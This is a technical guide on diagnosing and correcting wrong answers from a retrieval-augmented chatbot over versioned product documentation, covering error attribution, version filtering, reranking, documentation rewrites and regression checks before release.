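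The team should repeat each run a few times and try both orders of the two passages. If the model answers correctly from the gold passage only when the team pastes in the whole page, the program probably cut the text in the wrong place. If the model answers correctly in the third and fourth runs but fails when given all the retrieved passages, including the gold one, another passage may be interfering. Removing the passages one at a time should show which one.

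The run without passages shows whether retrieval caused the wrong answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 facts that had changed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They gave models an outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without one. In one test with about 50 questions per model, the document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. With that instruction, the rate was lowest for software, at 17% to 35%.

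### Sorting many errors at once

Four runs per question are practical for dozens of errors but slow for thousands. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a quicker rule that uses two scores. If the retrieved text lacks the needed information, the rule attributes the error to the search. If the text has that information but does not support the answer, the rule attributes the error to the model. If both scores are adequate, a person checks the reference answer and the judge.

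The rule gave the correct cause for 91% of 600 simulated errors with planted causes. The causes of real errors may be less clear. If the prompt contains both timeout pages and the model answers "30 seconds", a judge could rate that answer as supported by the version 2 page. Both scores would then look adequate, even though the model took its answer from a distractor.

Errors can also be spread fairly evenly across causes. In an analysis of 200 errors by one system, *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% to retrieval and 31.0% to the model's failure to use the right evidence. Many of the retrieval errors occurred because the collection did not contain the information, so no change to the search could have fixed them.

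When an agent searches repeatedly, an early mistake can misdirect every later search. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) records each query and its results so that a developer can restart the agent from any point. For a question that compares version 2 with version 3, the developer could replace the results of the second search with the gold passage and let the agent continue from there.

### Matching the correction to the cause

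| Cause | What to try first | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The documentation lacks the answer | Write the missing page | A writer's time |
| The search missed the answer | Filter by version, then raise k | Labels on every page, longer prompts |
| The model ignored the passage | Tell the model to trust the passages over its memory, or change the model | More harm from outdated pages |
| The model preferred a distractor | Filter or rerank, and label each passage | Extra processing for every question |
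| The documentation is wrong | Correct the page | Checking the fact against the product |

Fixing one cause of wrong answers can make another worse. Telling the model to rely on the retrieved passages helps when it ignores the version 3 page but hurts when the search returns only the version 2 page.

General improvements leave many errors uncorrected. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) induced errors by altering a retrieval system's documents or settings. They then tried three repairs: a larger k, reranking by a language model, and a stronger answering model. Together, these fixed 43.1% of the errors. The repairs fixed 47% to 63% on four sets of financial questions but only 10.2% on a set about invented people and places.

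### Filtering by version

A version filter removes the version 2 page before BM25 ranks the results, so the version 3 page comes first. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes a similar filter by product category, which can also make searches faster.

The filter needs a correct label on every page. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system that answers questions about Chinese government rules in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*. They point out that a wrong label removes the right document completely, whereas a ranking that favoured the right version might still have found it. Their program therefore excludes a document only when confidence in its label is high, and otherwise uses the label to adjust the ranking. If too little evidence remains, the program relaxes one filter at a time in a fixed order,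 and it gives no answer if that fails too.

For product documentation, the program should relax the version filter last. If it dropped that filter first, it would retrieve the version 2 page again for the questions where that page does the most harm.

Wang and colleagues' system scored 97.7 out of 100 on 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, compared with 88.1 for a hosted search service. The two systems used different search methods, indexes and answering models, so the gap does not measure the effect of filtering. Every question had a source document, so the test did not cover unanswerable questions.

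The researchers use a separate field, rather than the text, to record that one document has replaced another. When version 3 comes out, a team that does this can mark the version 2 page as replaced without reindexing its text.

The program also needs the user's version number. If the user does not name a release, the chatbot that Khamsepour and colleagues built for Ciena searches the documentation for the latest one. A version 2 user who asks for "the default timeout" would then get the version 3 value.

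Questions about changes recorded in release notes need a different route. The program that Stuhlmann and colleagues built recognised only 70.5% to 77.9% of them, compared with at least 96.5% of the questions in every other category. Questions about changes usually name a version, so the program can mistake them for ordinary questions about that version.

During indexing, their program compares each pair of consecutive versions of a document and stores a description of every difference, which covers changes that no page mentions. In the timeout example, this could produce "The default timeout changed from 30 seconds to 5,000 milliseconds in version 3." Without these descriptions, accuracy on questions about such changes fell by 28 points on average. Generating them takes one extra model call for each pair of versions.

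A small test shows why a team should look at the causes of wrong answers as well as the total score. *ContextNest* (2026), from a company that makes document management software, used BM25 on 30 questions whose answers had changed between document versions. Removing the old versions from the index did not raise the score. The model answered 28 questions correctly with them in the index and 27 without them.

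When the index included old versions, one search returned an archived standard and two unrelated pages, and the model confidently described an error format that the standard no longer used. On another question, BM25 missed the right page with or without the old versions, and the model abstained. A version filter could prevent the first error but not the second.

### Reranking the results

If the right passage ranks just below the cut-off, a reranker may move it up, although processing every candidate takes longer than a BM25 search. The reranker cannot recover a page that BM25 missed, so BM25 should pass it more candidates than the language model will receive, perhaps 20 to 50. The wrong passages that remain at the top after reranking may be the most convincing ones, as the tests on distractors showed.

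In *RECTIFY*, Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) tested reranking as a repair for specific errors. They asked 100 questions about invented companies and found 16 BM25 cases that needed repair. A reranker improved all seven cases in which irrelevant passages had crowded the results. Raising k from 3 to 6 improved five of the eight cases that needed evidence from several documents and made one worse.

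These numbers are small, and the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote and graded the answers. The researchers also reran only the failed cases, so they could not tell whether the reranker made any correct answers wrong.

Ranking newer pages higher is an easier option. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a reranker that considered dates reduced errors from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it favour the outdated document. Favouring newer pages would also be the wrong choice for users still on version 2.

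### Having a model assess each passage

A language model can also rate each passage before another call writes the answer. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much of this rating is worthwhile. They gave every method the same questions, candidate passages and answer prompt, and the same limit on how many passages it could send to the answering model.

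In the simplest method, a model rates the relevance of each passage from 0 to 5, and the program keeps the five with the highest ratings. Another method rates the quality of each passage three times and averages the ratings. The researchers tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of questions. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | No assessment | One rating | Three ratings |
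| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting web pages | 65.4 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| People or things with the same name, plus false passages | 17.3 | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| General knowledge, from Wikipedia | 34.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |

Rating each passage once gave a small but reliable gain on all three sets. The third column is slightly higher for general knowledge because the instruction was different, since a single quality rating did about as well as three. Neither extra assessors nor voting between several answers added a reliable gain.

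Most of the benefit came from choosing which passages to include, so it was largest when few could fit. On the conflicting web pages, Llama-3.1-70B gained 11.4 points with three passages in the prompt but only 2.1 with ten. The average also includes a loss by Mistral-7B, which fell from 65.8% to 63.7% on those questions with five passages.

Rating each of ten candidates once adds ten model calls to every question, and rating each three times adds 30. Small rerankers were competitive without these calls. For Mistral-7B on the general-knowledge questions, one reached 36.2%, compared with 33.8% for the relevance rating and 32.6% for no assessment. A small reranker is therefore the better first choice for a documentation team.

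Neither method reliably protects against a convincing wrong passage. When the researchers mixed in passages written to support a wrong answer, one rating raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 41.6% to 47.8%. With passages from other questions instead, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 78.2%.

The version 2 page is of the harder kind, because by any ordinary standard it is relevant to a question about the default timeout. The rating instruction could say "Give 0 if the passage covers a different version from the question", but Lee and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

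### Rewriting the documentation

If a page is missing or wrong, someone has to write or correct it. Rewriting can also help when the model misreads a correct page. In 2024, Packowski and colleagues at IBM reported that simple changes to documentation could greatly improve answers. They controlled the text but could do little to adjust the search or the models, so they worked on the text.

The researchers tested this with 189 questions about the Earth, including the one about carbon dioxide levels. Small edits to the source articles raised the success rate to 100%. Because they edited the articles after seeing which questions failed, the result shows that rewriting can fix known errors, but not how much it would help with new questions.

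From this work and from monitoring their own products, they wrote guidelines for other writers:

- Give tables column headings and avoid merged cells.
- Explain in words what a picture shows.
- Add a summary to a long procedure.
- Introduce each list with a clear sentence.
- Avoid lists inside lists.

IBM's records also show how one repair can expose another fault. These are the results for valid user questions in two months:

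| Share of valid questions | July | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation contained the answer | 60% | 75% |
| Search also found it | 42% | 40% |
| User received a helpful answer | 32% | 27% |

Writers had filled many of the gaps by December, but the search had become worse at finding the right page, and fewer users received a helpful answer. The team could trace the decline to the search because reviewers had recorded each stage separately.

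Ahmed and colleagues provide later and better-controlled evidence for one kind of edit. They showed models the same outdated text with questions dated before and after the advice changed. Dates alone made little difference. Once the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. The models chose between two listed answers, which is easier than writing one.

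For the version 2 page, this suggests adding a note such as "Version 3 uses a different value." But BM25 would match the "3" in the note, which would raise the page's score on the timeout question. Without a version filter, the builder should therefore add the note to the passage's label in the prompt, not to the indexed text.

In *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026), a model picks out the sentences that support an answer and combines them into a new document for the collection. The model also adds other names for the subject so that the document is easier to find. With versioned documentation, such a document could mix facts from two releases, and it would be one more copy to update. A writer should approve it before it is added.

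### Using experts' corrections

A support engineer who changes "30 seconds" to "5,000 milliseconds" in a draft reply helps only one customer, so the correction should go to the documentation first. If a version 3 page gives the old value, a writer can correct it for everyone who reads it, whether or not they use the assistant. The team then updates the index and deletes any saved answers based on the old text. If the page was already right, the team can use the four runs to find what else to repair.

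The question should then join the test set, with a record like this:

```
Question:      What is the default timeout in version 3?
Right answer:  5,000 milliseconds (5 seconds)
Gold passage:  Configuration guide, version 3
Known error:   30 seconds (the version 2 value)
Cause:         The search returned only the version 2 page
```

Packowski and colleagues recommend collecting questions, pages and answers in this way for automatic tests. Their team also spent 30 minutes a week reviewing results and fixing problems. Users rated fewer than 1% of answers, too few to replace this work. A user who believes a confident wrong answer also has no reason to report it.

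The team should keep some of the corrected questions out of its day-to-day tuning. Otherwise it may choose settings that work only for the questions it tuned on.

### A check before every release

Asking the same set of questions before and after a change can show whether it has corrected one kind of answer and broken another. The set should include questions about the current version, questions about older versions, and questions that the documentation cannot answer. The old-version questions matter because a team could eliminate the timeout error by hiding every version 2 page, which would leave customers who still use that version without the right answers.

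Kim and colleagues kept only questions that their system answered correctly with the documentation and incorrectly without it, so the test measures retrieval. A release check also needs some questions that the model can answer from memory, because an outdated page can cause it to get them wrong.

Suppose a team is considering a new model and tests it on 200 questions:

| Questions | System | Correct answers | Confident errors | Abstentions |
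| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 3 (100) | Current | 78 | 10 | 12 |
| | New | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Version 2 (50) | Current | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| | New | 41 | 6 | 3 |
| Unanswerable (50) | Current | None possible | 8 | 42 |
| | New | None possible | 20 | 30 |
| All (200) | Current | 118 | 22 | 60 |
| | New | 127 | 35 | 38 |

With the new model, accuracy on the 150 answerable questions rises from 79% to 85%, but confident errors rise from 22 to 35, mostly because the model invents answers to unanswerable questions. By the earlier scoring, the new system is worse whenever c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above 0.69. The team could try a stricter instruction to abstain, then rerun the whole check.

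The check is necessary after any change to the model, the index or the documentation, even one that looks harmless. Kim and colleagues started with questions that their system had answered correctly in all ten trials. Moving the points where the program split the documents into passages caused failures in 7% to 11% of the tests. Their system used embeddings and gave the model only one passage, so a system that retrieves five may be less sensitive to such changes.

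The expected answers also change with the documentation. For example, "What is the default timeout in version 4?" cannot be answered until someone publishes the version 4 page. The team should update the expected answer from that page before running the check, so that the new system's replies do not influence the answer key.
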